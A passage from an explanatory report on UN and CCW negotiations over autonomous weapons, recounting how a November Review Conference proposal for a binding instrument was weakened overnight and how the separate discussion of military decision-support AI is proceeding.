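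The Review Conference in November was supposed to decide on that. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

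States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, since either Russia or the United States can veto the eventual text.

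The UN is discussing decision-support systems separately from weapons, and more slowly. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC responded with its recommendations on tactical patience and cross-checking. Those recommendations address the problem of an officer with too many target nominations more directly than any of the weapons texts, but they don't bind any state. The organisation Article 36 thinks the wider discussions have so far offered a "broadly permissive framework" that risks validating a slide into more automated violence.
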